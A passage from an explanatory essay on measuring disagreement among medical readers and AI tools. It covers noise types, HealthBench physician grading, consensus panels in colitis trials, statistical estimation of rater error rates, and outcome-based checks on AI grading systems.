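|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 4.5 |
| B | 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 5.5 |
| C | 4 | 2 | 7 | 5 | 4.5 |
| A, a month later | 2 | 5 | 4 | 7 | 4.5 |

Reader B scores every video one point higher than reader A, which is level noise. Reader C has the same average as reader A but ranks the videos differently, which is pattern noise. The changes in reader A's own scores for videos 2 and 3 are occasion noise.

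Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, set out how the parts add up:

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

System noise is the total variation between people who judge the same case. In this equation, pattern noise includes occasion noise, because nobody can tell a one-off reading from a lasting quirk until someone repeats the reading. Dlugos and colleagues call a lasting quirk stable pattern noise, and give the example of a doctor who once missed an important diagnosis in a farmer and now sends every farmer with chest pain for an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries.

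Dlugos and colleagues also misleadingly equate level noise with inter-rater variability and pattern noise with intra-rater variability. Level, pattern and occasion noise can all make two readers disagree, while a repeat reading by the same person measures only occasion noise. In the colitis study, kappa between different readers was 0.47 in both groups, and kappa for repeat readings by the same person was 0.51 in one group and 0.56 in the other. This suggests that occasion noise caused a good part of the disagreement between readers, although the repeat figures come from only 80 pairs of readings.

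The three kinds of noise describe how judgements vary, but not why. A low threshold for calling something disease shows up as level noise, whether it comes from caution or poor skill. A slip of attention and a change of mind about a borderline case both usually show up as occasion noise. In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'* (Nesterak), Kahneman points out that researchers can measure noise without knowing the correct answer, and that nobody can identify it in a single judgement. Measuring noise therefore cannot show which of two doctors is wrong.

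Sibony and Sunstein call noise a form of error and compare it to shots scattered around a target. The comparison fits the missed breast mass, where there is a correct answer, but it fits the two gastroenterologists less well if they differ only in how they weigh a miss against a false alarm. Sibony and Sunstein themselves say that pattern noise reflects people's values, preferences and tastes.

### Disagreement in HealthBench

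Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, looked for the sources of disagreement in a much larger set of judgements. HealthBench is OpenAI's test of how well language models answer health questions. To check its grading, physicians read models' answers and marked whether each met a particular criterion. The data contain 60,896 yes-or-no judgements by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, each pairing one answer with one of 34 criteria. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

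Borgohain and Mariathas divided the variance of the yes-or-no labels into three parts:

| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Which physician judged | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Which rubric applied | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Residual (everything else) | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The physician's share of the variance measures level noise, and it matters more than 2.4% suggests. A variance of 0.0043 is a standard deviation of about 6.6 percentage points. Since the average pass rate is about 76%, a physician one standard deviation more lenient than average would pass about 82% of answers, and an equally strict one about 69%.

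Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the 81.8% residual as pattern and occasion noise, but it also includes differences between cases, because their statistical model has no term for the case. If every physician agrees that one answer meets a criterion and another fails it, that difference still counts towards the residual.

Their figures allow a rough correction. When two physicians judge each case, the variance due to disagreement is half the disagreement rate, or about 0.11. That is 62% of the total variance of 0.18, leaving 38% for differences between cases. The rubrics explain about 16 of those 38 percentage points. So of the 82 points in the residual, about 22 are differences between answers that the physicians agreed on, and about 60 are pattern and occasion noise.

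Yes-or-no labels also inflate the residual. Suppose two physicians would score a borderline answer 49 and 51 out of 100, and the pass mark is 50. The first marks it "no" and the second "yes", which is the largest difference the labels can record. Any yes-or-no grading with many borderline answers will leave a large residual, even if the physicians' opinions are close.

The disagreement rate is also hard to interpret because 94.1% of cases had exactly two graders, so most disagreements are one against one. A rate of 22.5% could mean that physicians would split evenly on 45% of cases and agree on the rest, or that on every case about 13% of physicians would dissent. Nobody graded the same case twice, so the data cannot separate pattern noise from occasion noise. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that occasion noise might make up 20% to 40% of the residual, but they base this on repeat readings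 of breast biopsies, a very different task.

They also looked for features that predict disagreement, which limits how closely an automated grader can match the physicians, but found few. The rubric explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. No two medical specialties differed reliably, and removing the votes of seven unusual physicians changed the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Physicians did disagree more about answers of middling quality, as the colitis readers did about disease of middling severity. But the study measured quality by the share of physicians who passed the answer, so part of that pattern follows from the measure itself.

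The clearest difference involved missing information. For 8,526 cases, a separate group of judgements by physicians had already classified the uncertainty in the user's question:

| Uncertainty in the question | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |

Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that filling gaps in the questions would reduce disagreement. That is plausible, but the classification explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most disagreement would probably remain. The first category also combines missing information with vague wording. The comparison doesn't adjust for the rubrics either, which may have been harder to apply for questions with missing context. Criteria about whether a model sought more context had the highest disagreement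 rate of any group, at 30.0%.

The physicians were judging a model's answer against a criterion, not diagnosing or treating a patient. Two doctors who would choose different treatments can still agree that an answer explains the uncertainty properly. The low figure for genuine medical uncertainty, 13.4%, therefore does not show that doctors mostly agree about medicine when the evidence is unclear.

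## Does a third reader or a panel settle the matter?

A drug trial has to establish whether each patient was ill enough to join and whether each one improved, so trials use fixed rules to turn specialists' conflicting readings into a single score. Trials of ulcerative colitis treatments are useful for studying these rules because researchers have applied several of them to the same videos and compared the results.

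Most of these trials use the Mayo endoscopic score:

| Score | Disease | Typical signs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Normal or inactive | None of the signs below |
| 1 | Mild | Redness, fainter blood vessels, mild friability |
| 2 | Moderate | Marked redness, no visible vessel pattern, friability, erosions |
| 3 | Severe | Spontaneous bleeding, ulcers |

Patients often need a score of at least 2 to enter a trial, and a final score of 0 or 1 counts as improvement. The line between 1 and 2 therefore affects both entry and outcome, but the descriptions of both scores include friability (bleeding when the endoscope touches the bowel lining). Daperno (2023), in *Endoscopy in IBD*, notes that friability is hard to judge from a recording. The worst patch determines the whole score, so a patient with one small ulcer gets the same 3 as a patient with deep ulcers throughout the colon.

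The doctor who performs the endoscopy, called the local reader, knows the patient and may hope to enrol them. A central reader scores the recording elsewhere, without knowing which treatment the patient received. *Alternative Endoscopy Reading Paradigms Determine Score Reliability and Effect Size* (Reinisch, Pradhan and colleagues, 2023) describes central reading as a requirement of both the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Medicines Agency (EMA). The FDA's 2015 draft guidance, however, favoured central reading but accepted local readings, even in large trials, if the researchers controlled bias in some other way. Local readers have the clear advantage of being able to go back for a second look.

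### Three ways to resolve a split

Suppose the local reader scores a video 1 and the central reader scores it 3. In an open consensus, a panel watches the video and discusses it until its members agree. In adjudication, a third person sees both scores and decides. In a blinded vote, a third reader scores the video without knowing that anyone disagreed.

Ahmad, Gottlieb and Hussain (2015), in *The 2 + 1 paradigm*, describe a blinded vote. The local reader and one central reader score each video independently, and if they agree, their score is final. If they disagree, a second central reader scores the video without seeing the earlier scores or knowing how many people have already read it. Any score that two of the three readers share becomes final. If all three differ, the median is used, so scores of 3, 2 and 0 give a 2. If the second central reader finds the video unreadable, the local reader's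 score is final.

Reinisch and colleagues describe a version of the scheme in which the third reader's score is final. Under that rule, the same scores of 3, 2 and 0 would give a 0, and a patient with moderate disease would be recorded as having none.

Ahmad and colleagues prefer a blinded third reader to an adjudicator, who often has to choose between the two existing scores even if both are wrong. Kahan, Feagan and Jairath (2017), in *A comparison of approaches for adjudicating outcomes in clinical trials*, warn that in open discussion one dominant member can sway the others, so that the group acts as a single reader. But discussion lets one reader point out an ulcer that another overlooked, which a blinded vote does not allow.

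### The mesalamine trial

*The role of centralized reading of endoscopy in a randomized controlled trial* (2013) reports a trial in which Feagan, Sandborn and colleagues gave mesalamine, an anti-inflammatory drug, or a placebo to 281 patients with mild to moderate ulcerative colitis. To enter, a patient needed a score of at least 2 from a local reader, on a scale much like the Mayo score. A single central reader also scored the endoscopy videos but could not block anyone's entry, because internet connections in 2009 were too slow to send the videos in time.

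The central reader would have rejected 31% of the patients. Leaving them out changed the result:

| Patients counted | In remission on mesalamine | In remission on placebo | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone the local readers admitted | 42 of 140 (30.0%) | 29 of 141 (20.6%) | 0.069 |
| Those the central reader found eligible | 31 of 107 (29.0%) | 12 of 87 (13.8%) | 0.011 |
| Those the central reader ruled out | 11 of 33 (33%) | 17 of 54 (31%) | |

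The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the drug had no effect, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. The last row follows from the first two by subtraction.

The trial defined remission entirely by symptoms: normal stool frequency, no bleeding and no urgency. The central reader therefore affected which patients were counted but not whether they had recovered. This is easy to miss in later accounts such as the review *Artificial Intelligence in Inflammatory Bowel Disease Endoscopy* (Ahmad, East and colleagues, 2023), which presents 29.0% and 13.8% as the remission rates when a central reader reviewed the images.

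About a third of the patients the central reader ruled out went into remission, whether they took the drug or the placebo. That fits Feagan and colleagues' explanation that many of them had little inflammation to treat. But the central reader ruled out 38% of the placebo group and only 24% of the mesalamine group. Random assignment should have kept these shares similar, and chance would produce a gap this large in only about one trial in a hundred, so the second comparison deserves some caution.

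Feagan and colleagues suspect that local readers raised some scores to get patients into the trial. At the first visit, the central reader gave a lower score than the local reader for 35% of patients and a higher one for 20%. By week 10, when eligibility no longer depended on the score, the figures were 13% and 11%. Practice does not seem to explain the change, because agreement was no better for patients who joined late than for those who joined early.

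Honest mistakes could produce part of the same pattern. Patients whom a local reader accidentally scores too high enter the trial, while those scored too low stay out, so a second reading of the admitted patients will tend to be lower even if nobody is biased. Friability was also the most common source of disagreement, and under this trial's rules any friability meant a score of at least 2. The doctor holding the endoscope may sometimes have been right about friability and the central reader wrong.

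The researchers checked the central reader's consistency by having seven experts, including that reader, score 50 of the trial's videos three times each. The ICC was 0.79 between experts and 0.88 for the central reader's repeat scores, so the reader was consistent and broadly in line with the other experts. But the videos came from weeks 6 and 10, when patients' conditions probably varied more than at entry, and a wider range of cases raises the ICC. All seven also worked from recordings, so they shared any difficulty in judging friability from video.

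Central reading can also make a drug look less effective. *A randomized clinical trial of mesalazine suppository* (2014) tested the same drug (mesalazine is another name for mesalamine) in 129 patients, with a central panel that used still images and a consensus procedure. According to Ahmad, Gottlieb and Hussain, the panel's review narrowed the difference between drug and placebo.

### TURANDOT

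TURANDOT was a trial of the antibody ontamalimab in 357 patients with ulcerative colitis. Before anyone knew which patients had received the drug, the researchers noticed that some videos with a local score of 0 had a central score of 3. They had the same company's central readers score every video again. Each round drew on a pool of five readers with the same training, so the comparison is between two rounds of reading rather than two particular readers.

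When Reinisch and colleagues later compared the scores, the ICC between the two central readings at the start of the trial was only 0.475. Their abstract says the readings disagreed on more than 40% of scores, but their results section reports exact agreement of 68.6% at the start and 62.5% at week 12, so disagreement was 31.4% and 37.5%. The paper does not reconcile these figures. Exact agreement was higher at the start than at week 12 even though the ICC was lower, probably because nearly all patients scored 2 or 3 at the start, which left little real variation between them.

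The choice of reader greatly affected how successful the treatment appeared. At week 12, local readers judged that 31.5% of patients had improved, while the first central readers judged that only 18.3% had, a difference of about 43 patients in a group of 327. Local readers knew that the patients had been through twelve weeks of the trial and may have expected improvement, but they had also examined the bowel directly. We cannot tell from the scores alone which group was closer to the truth.

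When the two central readings differed, both readers joined a third on a video call and agreed on a final score. When the readings matched, the shared score automatically became the consensus.

| Scores compared | ICC at the start | ICC at week 12 |
|---|---|---|
| First and second central readings | 0.475 | 0.775 |
| Consensus and first central reading | 0.812 | 0.939 |
| Consensus and second central reading | 0.881 | 0.936 |
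| Local reading and first central reading | 0.682 | 0.803 |
| Local reading and consensus | 0.694 | 0.791 |

Much of the rise from 0.475 to above 0.8, which Reinisch and colleagues interpret as a benefit of consensus, follows from how they built the consensus score. The two central readings matched on 68.6% of videos at the start, so the consensus had to match both of them on those videos. If the panel had settled every other video by tossing a coin between the two scores, it would have added no information about the patients, yet the consensus would still have matched each reading on about 84% of videos (68.6% plus half of 31.4%).

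A consensus score tends to agree with the readings that went into it, even when those readings are random. If two readers answer "active" or "inactive" at random without opening the videos, and a coin settles their disagreements, they agree with each other half the time, giving a kappa of 0. The consensus still matches each of them 75% of the time, giving a kappa of 0.5.

Comparing the consensus with the local readings is more informative, because the local readers had no part in the panel's decisions. The consensus agreed with the local readings about as well as the first central reading alone did, with a slightly higher ICC at the start and a slightly lower one at week 12. This does not mean the panel failed, since the local readings may have been wrong. A better test of reproducibility would be to give the same videos to a second, separate panel, which TURANDOT did not do.

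Reinisch and colleagues also report that consensus scores were among the best at separating the two most effective doses from placebo. There is a reason to take this seriously. Kahan and colleagues show that if readers make errors at the same rate in both groups, as they should when they do not know the treatment, the errors shrink the measured effect:

measured difference = true difference × (1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate)

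With both error rates at 15%, a true difference of 20 percentage points would appear as 14. A larger measured difference could therefore mean that the panel made fewer errors. But chance also affects these differences, and the researchers compared seven ways of combining the readings after the trial ended, so choosing the method that makes a drug look most effective would be a poor way to find the most accurate one.

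### A panel as the reference for an AI tool

Regulators have also accepted a panel's verdict as the reference standard for an AI system. PathAI's tool AIM-NASH grades liver biopsies in trials for MASH (formerly called NASH), a disease in which fat builds up in the liver and causes inflammation and scarring. The tool grades fat, inflammation, scarring and ballooning, a swelling of damaged liver cells.

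The EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) describes how PathAI set what it called the "ground truth". Two liver pathologists graded each biopsy, and if they differed, a third broke the tie without knowing what the disagreement was. Other pathologists graded the biopsies individually for comparison. The kappas below come from a test of the tool working alone on about 600 biopsies. They penalise each disagreement in proportion to its size. The last two columns show how often grades matched exactly.

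| Feature | Tool and panel (kappa) | Individual pathologists and panel (kappa) | Tool, same slide scanned at different sites | Pairs of pathologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | 0.679 | 0.724 | 85.6% | 70.3% |
| Inflammation | 0.412 | 0.402 | 84.7% | 45.3% |
| Ballooning | 0.597 | 0.430 | 91.2% | 55.6% |
| Scarring | 0.654 | 0.630 | 86.8% | 61.5% |

On ballooning, the tool agreed with the panel clearly better than individual pathologists did. On the other three features, it met the study's test for being not much worse than the pathologists.

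The results for inflammation are harder to interpret. The tool usually gave the same grade when a different site scanned the slide, but it agreed only moderately with the panel. It could be repeating the same mistake, or the panel's grades could be unreliable. The second explanation is plausible because individual pathologists agreed with the panel no better than the tool did. A second panel grading the same slides would have helped to distinguish between them. PathAI used two panels, but each graded about half of the slides, so their verdicts cannot be compared.

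Shared habits could also raise the agreement between the tool and the panel. PathAI trained the tool on grades from ten liver pathologists and had it estimate each one's bias, so that the finished tool could leave those biases out. This corrects for a pathologist who grades more severely than the others, but not for a tendency that all ten share. If the panel's pathologists have the same tendency, it will make the tool seem more accurate.

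The EMA accepted AIM-NASH in 2025 as an aid to a single pathologist, who reviews each grade and accepts or rejects it. The agency expects this combination to replace the panel of three in trials. In PathAI's proposed workflow, the pathologist can accept a grade within one point of their own, while a two-point difference sends the slide to a second pathologist. Ballooning has only three grades, 0 to 2, so only a disagreement between 0 and 2 would trigger a second opinion. PathAI plans to keep comparing samples of the tool's grades with panel verdicts after trials adopt it.

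The US FDA (2025) followed on December 8, 2025, qualifying AIM-NASH as its first AI drug development tool and leaving the pathologist fully responsible for the final reading. It based the decision on studies in which pathologists using the tool matched an expert consensus about as well as individual pathologists did. These studies are good evidence that the tool can do the experts' job about as well as they can, but they don't show whether the experts' consensus is correct.

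### When another reader helps

Kahan and colleagues calculated how much a majority vote can reduce errors. Suppose each reader wrongly reports active disease in 10% of the patients who have none. If three readers make their mistakes independently, the majority is wrong only when at least two of them are wrong about the same patient:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

The false-positive rate falls from 10% to 2.8%, and the decision becomes easier to reproduce. Two single readers would agree on 82% of these patients, while two separate panels of three would agree on about 95%.

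The benefit disappears if the readers all make the same mistakes. Kahan and colleagues simulated trials in which each reader had false-positive and false-negative rates of 20%. When the correlation between readers was low (0.10), using three readers instead of one raised the chance of detecting a real treatment effect from 40.1% to 55.9%. When the correlation was very high (0.90), the chance rose only from 39.6% to 39.7%. Close agreement within a panel can therefore come from shared skill or shared error, and the agreement figure does not distinguish between them.

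These calculations assume that each patient has a true but unknown outcome. That assumption fits when one reader overlooks an ulcer, but it fits less well when readers see the same signs and disagree about where mild disease becomes moderate. If three readers differ only in their cut-offs, the majority verdict always matches that of the reader with the middle cut-off. Replacing one reader can move the middle cut-off and change the verdict on the same borderline videos.

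A somewhat arbitrary cut-off can still be good enough for a trial, because a panel that does not know who received the drug applies the same rule to both groups, and a doctor's wish to recruit a patient has less influence on the score. If a model scores a video 1 and the panel scores it 2, the model has departed from the trial's reference standard. Showing that the model was wrong about the patient would require evidence from outside the panel, such as a biopsy or the later course of the disease.

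## Can statistics or later outcomes show who was right?

A panel usually gives each member one vote, although some members may be much more reliable than others. Statisticians can estimate each member's reliability from the pattern of agreement, without a biopsy or other outside check. Researchers can also compare the members' readings with what happens to the patients. Both methods can expose errors across many cases, but neither helps much with a single borderline case.

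### Estimating error rates without the right answers

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate raters' error rates when nobody knows the patients' true condition. In their data, five anaesthetists had rated the health of 45 patients before surgery on a four-point scale, using a standard form about each one. Their model assumes that every patient has a hidden true class. Each rater's error rates are the probabilities of giving each possible answer for patients of each true class.

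If we knew the true classes, we could find the error rates by counting. If we knew the error rates, we could find the probability of each class for each patient. We would multiply the share of patients in that class by the probability of each reader's answer given that class, then scale the results to add up to 1. Since we know neither, the method starts with a guess and alternates between the two calculations until the numbers stop changing.

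Suppose three readers each classify the same 20 polyps:

| Reader A | Reader B | Reader C | Polyps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serrated | Serrated | Serrated | 6 |
| Serrated | Serrated | Hyperplastic | 2 |
| Serrated | Hyperplastic | Serrated | 1 |
| Hyperplastic | Serrated | Serrated | 1 |
| Hyperplastic | Hyperplastic | Hyperplastic | 6 |
| Hyperplastic | Hyperplastic | Serrated | 2 |
| Hyperplastic | Serrated | Hyperplastic | 1 |
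| Serrated | Hyperplastic | Hyperplastic | 1 |

The majority vote is a convenient first guess, and it labels ten polyps serrated and ten hyperplastic. Readers A and B each match it on nine of the ten polyps of each type, and reader C matches it on eight, so the first estimates of their accuracy are 90%, 90% and 80%.

Now take a polyp that A and B call serrated and C calls hyperplastic:

- if it is serrated: 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.081
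- if it is hyperplastic: 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.004

The probability that it is serrated is 0.081 / 0.085, or about 95%. If B dissents instead, the same calculation gives 0.036 / (0.036 + 0.009), or 80%. Both votes are two to one, but B's dissent lowers the probability more because B seems more reliable.

In the next round, the polyp with the 80% probability counts as 0.8 of a serrated polyp and 0.2 of a hyperplastic one. The estimated accuracies fall slightly, to 89% for A and B and 77% for C. After more rounds they settle at about 89% and 76%.

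The method can also overrule a majority. If A were right 95% of the time and B and C only 70%, and the two types were equally common, A would have a 78% chance of being right when B and C both disagreed with A.

Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, applied a newer version of the model to the anaesthetists' ratings. It left almost no doubt about the class of 40 of the 45 patients. For one of the other five, it gave a 62% probability of class 2. When they applied a faster method, which keeps only the single best estimate of each error rate, to the same ratings, that probability rose to 98%. Pullin and colleagues advise against relying on the faster method because it tends to be overconfident.

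### How many readers are needed?

Two readers are not enough, however many cases they read. For a yes-or-no finding, their answers can combine in four ways. The four frequencies must add up to 100%, so only three can vary freely. But there are five unknowns: how common the finding is, and each reader's false-positive and false-negative rates.

The invented table of 200 polyps used earlier to explain kappa can't show which reader was right. Reader A called 100 of them serrated, reader B called 80 serrated, and they agreed on 160. If A was always right, B missed 30 serrated polyps and raised 10 false alarms. If B was always right, A missed 10 and raised 30 false alarms. Both explanations fit the table, as do many others in which both readers make mistakes.

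A third reader raises the number of free frequencies to seven (2³ − 1). The number of unknowns also rises to seven, with two error rates for each reader and one overall frequency for the finding. The unknowns can then usually be worked out.

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, found a way to estimate error rates with only two readers or tests by using them in two populations. Each population supplies three free frequencies, six in all. If the error rates are the same in both populations, there are also six unknowns, made up of four error rates and two disease frequencies. The disease must be more common in one population than in the other, or the second population adds no new information.

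They tried this with two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test, on 555 people in a school district and 1,322 in a sanatorium. The method estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second had the disease, and that Mantoux missed 3.4% of cases and Tine 3.1%. Among 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been confirmed by growing the bacteria in a laboratory, the tests had missed 3.0% and 3.3%. The close match is encouraging, but the confirmed cases came from the same sanatorium study and can't be used to check the method's false-positive estimates.

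The assumption of equal error rates may be harder to meet with human readers. Pathologists agree much more often about thick melanomas than thin ones, for example, so the same pathologists may well make fewer mistakes at a hospital that sees mostly thick tumours.

Even with enough readers or populations, the calculation always has a mirror-image solution. Readers who are right 90% of the time produce the same pattern of agreement as readers who are wrong 90% of the time, if the true classes are also swapped, so researchers have to assume the readers are better than chance.

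### Shared errors

The calculations above also assume that readers make their mistakes independently. Hui and Walter consider this reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test. The assumption is less obviously true of two skin tests, or of two doctors looking at the same picture.

Suppose reader C was right about all 20 polyps in the example. Readers A and B trained under the same teacher and picked up a bad habit that led both to misread the four polyps on which they outvoted C. Each also made two mistakes alone. A and B would then each be right 70% of the time, but the readings would be exactly those in the table. The method would still rate A and B at 89% and C at 76%, so it would wrongly rank C as the least accurate.

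Torrance (1994) found the same bias in simulations. The estimated error rates were too low for readers who shared mistakes and too high for independent readers in the same group. Torrance considered these methods most dangerous when a disease is rare and false positives are common, as in many screening programmes.

Ratings can share errors for reasons other than a common teacher. One of the five anaesthetists rated every patient three times, and the basic model treats those ratings as independent evidence, so any error that anaesthetist made consistently would count three times.

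Some cases are also harder than others, so even readers who work independently may make mistakes on the same ones. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) adds a measure of each case's difficulty to the statistical model. This addresses one cause of shared errors, but it would not reveal a mistaken belief that all the readers had learned.

### When there may be no true class

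In Dawid and Skene's model, every case has a true class, even if the categories have no natural boundary. Suppose three readers agree exactly on the severity of 20 colitis videos, scored from 0 to 8, but use different cut-offs for "active disease". Reader A starts at 2, B at 4 and C at 6. Eight videos score below 2, and four fall into each of the bands that start at 2, 4 and 6.

The error rates that best fit these answers make reader B look perfect. Reader A appears to raise false alarms on 4 of 12 inactive videos, and reader C appears to miss 4 of 8 active ones. Like a majority vote, the calculation only identifies the reader with the middle cut-off. With a different group of readers, reader A or reader C could look perfect instead.

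Pullin and colleagues say their software estimates the true class "to the extent that this is meaningful and well-defined". Han and colleagues call what they estimate "consensus categories", a more accurate name when the readers differ over where to draw a line. As with a panel's verdict, showing that a model is wrong about the patient requires evidence that doesn't come from the readers.

### Knee pain

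Patients can provide some of that evidence. Radiologists grade knee osteoarthritis from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, by the damage they see on an X-ray. The grades match patients' pain poorly. Some people with low grades have severe pain, and some with visible damage have little or none.

In a 2021 study, researchers trained a neural network mainly to predict how much pain patients reported in each knee. The training data were 25,049 observations from 2,877 people in the United States. Each observation covered one knee at one visit. When the researchers tested the network on 11,320 observations from 1,295 other people, its score explained 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the radiologists' grade.

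The difference was larger for the gap in pain between Black patients and other patients. Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse on a 100-point scale. Comparing patients with the same grade from radiologists reduced this gap by only 9%, to 9.7 points, while comparing patients with the same network score reduced it by 43%, to 6.1 points. Much of the pain that the grades left unexplained was therefore linked to something visible in the X-rays.

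The researchers checked several simpler explanations. The network's score still predicted pain among patients of the same race, income and education, so the network had not simply learned to recognise who the patients were. The score also added information beyond the grade and 18 other features that radiologists record. When the researchers divided the score into five levels of the same sizes as the grade's, it matched the radiologists only 49% of the time, so it was not just a finer version of the grade. Nobody knows exactly which features of the knee the network used.

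The Kellgren–Lawrence scale measures visible damage, not pain, so the study does not show that the radiologists graded the X-rays incorrectly. If the network gives a high score to a knee that a radiologist grades 1, the score is wrong as an estimate of the grade but may be right about the pain. If surgeons required a high network score instead of a high grade, along with severe pain, the share of Black patients' knees potentially eligible for surgery would rise from 11% to 22%. The study did not test whether those patients would benefit from an operation.

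### Deaths from prostate cancer

Death from cancer is less subjective than pain, but it can take many years to observe. *Predicting prostate cancer specific-mortality with artificial intelligence-based Gleason grading* (Wulczyn, Nagpal and colleagues, 2021) studied men whose prostates had been removed at a hospital in Graz, Austria. Pathologists there had put each cancer into one of five grade groups based on the tumour's growth patterns. The researchers used an AI system to measure how much of each tumour showed each pattern, and turned the results into a risk score.

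The C-index measures roughly how often, in a pair of patients, the one who died of the cancer sooner had been rated the higher risk. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Among 1,517 patients, the C-index was 0.87 for the AI's score and 0.79 for the pathologists' grades. Only 53 of the men died of prostate cancer over a median follow-up of 11 years, so the size of the AI's advantage is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.15.

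The AI also did well where it disagreed with the pathologists. Of the 436 men the pathologists had put in the three highest grade groups, the AI put 181 in its two lowest risk groups, and none of those 181 died of prostate cancer. The AI had learned to recognise the patterns from pathologists' annotations, so a model trained on expert opinion can sometimes predict outcomes better than experts' routine reports.

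The comparison gives the AI one advantage. The researchers weighted the patterns by fitting them to deaths in the same group of patients, although they left each patient out when calculating that patient's own score. Nobody had tuned the pathologists' grades to the outcomes in Graz. However, Wulczyn and colleagues report similar results when they formed the risk groups in other ways, including by converting the AI's measurements directly into ordinary grades.

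Treatment could also have affected the comparison. A high grade can lead to radiotherapy, and if the radiotherapy works, the patient survives and the grade looks too high. Among the 1,327 men with no known further treatment, the AI still scored higher, 0.85 to 0.77. However, the treatment records came only from the hospital that performed the surgery, so some of these men may have been treated elsewhere.

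Researchers can also use outcomes to redraw the categories. *Artificial intelligence unravels interpretable malignancy grades of prostate cancer on histology images* describes a system with four risk groups, based on 2,647 patients followed for at least ten years. The new system predicted outcomes better than the existing five grade groups. This approach suits disputes over cut-offs because researchers can look for the line that best predicts what happens to patients, rather than decide which pathologist drew it correctly.

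### Very small polyps

For polyps, the usual outside check is a pathologist's report, but doctors have begun to question it for the smallest ones. Shahidi, Rex and colleagues (2020), in *Use of Endoscopic Impression, Artificial Intelligence, and Pathologist Interpretation to Resolve Discrepancies*, studied 644 polyps no larger than 3 mm that an experienced endoscopist had confidently identified as adenomas, a common type that can become cancerous. Pathologists disagreed with the endoscopist on 186 of them and reported 99 of those as normal tissue.

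The researchers then gave the endoscopist's images to an AI system, which agreed with the endoscopist on 168 of the 186 disputed growths, or 90%. They concluded that pathology should not be the gold standard for growths this small. But the AI gave the same answer about equally often whatever the pathologist had found:

| Pathologist's diagnosis | Growths | AI answered "adenoma" |
|---|---|---|
| Adenoma | 458 | 89.3% |
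| Normal tissue | 99 | 90.9% |
| Hyperplastic polyp | 85 | 89.4% |
| Sessile serrated polyp | 2 | 100% |

This is what we would expect if the endoscopist was right nearly every time and the pathologists' different answers were random mistakes. We would also expect it if the study included only growths that looked like adenomas to an expert, and the AI called almost all such growths adenomas. So the AI's agreement with the endoscopist doesn't show who was right. The two also judged the same images, so they could easily make the same mistakes. The endoscopist had chosen which images were clear enough to include, and held shares in a company developing AI for colonoscopy.

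Shahidi and colleagues plausibly explain some of the pathologists' results. A tiny polyp can break apart during removal, or the laboratory can cut the sample in the wrong place, leaving only normal tissue on the slide. The pathologist would have read the slide correctly but still be wrong about the polyp. Neither problem so easily explains the 87 growths in which a pathologist saw a different kind of polyp. The researchers suggest cutting new sections from the samples, which would provide new evidence rather than another opinion about the same photograph.

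People can also use problems with pathology to excuse a poor AI system. Lagström, Bräuner and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic performance of real-time characterization in artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, tested a different system at four Danish centres. Judged against pathology, it correctly identified 97% of adenomas but only 36% of the 178 other polyps, calling the remaining 114 adenomas.

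Lagström and colleagues doubt that pathologists' mistakes explain all of these false alarms, and their figures support this doubt. Pathologists had reported at most 29 of the 178 polyps as normal tissue. Even if all 29 were really adenomas and the AI had recognised every one, it would still have identified only 43% of the remaining non-adenomas.

### What outcomes cannot settle

A biopsy result depends on the pathologist who reads it, so it is weak evidence about findings such as breast atypia, which pathologists often diagnose differently on a second reading.

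The later course of a disease depends less on anyone's interpretation, but treatment often prevents anyone from observing it. Once an endoscopist removes a flat, pale polyp, nobody can find out whether it would have turned into cancer. Wulczyn and colleagues studied whole prostates partly because some men have surgery or radiotherapy after a biopsy and others are only monitored, which makes their outcomes hard to compare.

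Leaving polyps in place would not give a quick answer either. According to Lagström and colleagues, doctors must remove more than 2,000 polyps of 5 mm or less to prevent one case of bowel cancer. A study that waited for cancers to develop would need a huge number of patients and many years, and developers would probably have replaced the AI system long before the study finished.

Even one clear outcome cannot show whether an earlier judgement was reasonable. Suppose a gastroenterologist estimates a 15% chance that a polyp is serrated and leaves it alone, and it later proves to be serrated. The estimate may still have been the best anyone could have made from the image, since about 15 in every 100 polyps given that estimate should turn out to be serrated. If 40 in 100 did, the doctor's estimates would clearly be too low, but finding that out would take many cases.

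## Which disputed answers are errors?

A hospital that uses AI to draft X-ray reports must use the image, the patient's notes and other experts' opinions to decide whether a sentence is a hallucination, because it cannot wait years for outcomes. In *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi and Jongsma warn against assuming that when a doctor and an AI system disagree, one of them must be wrong. Medical decisions also involve values and different interpretations of risk.

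The decision could rest on any of four tests. An answer would count as a hallucination if:

- most qualified experts reject it (the majority test)
- no qualified expert would endorse it (the endorsement test)
- the evidence that the model received does not support it (the evidence test)
- it claims more certainty than the evidence allows (the certainty test)

### The majority test

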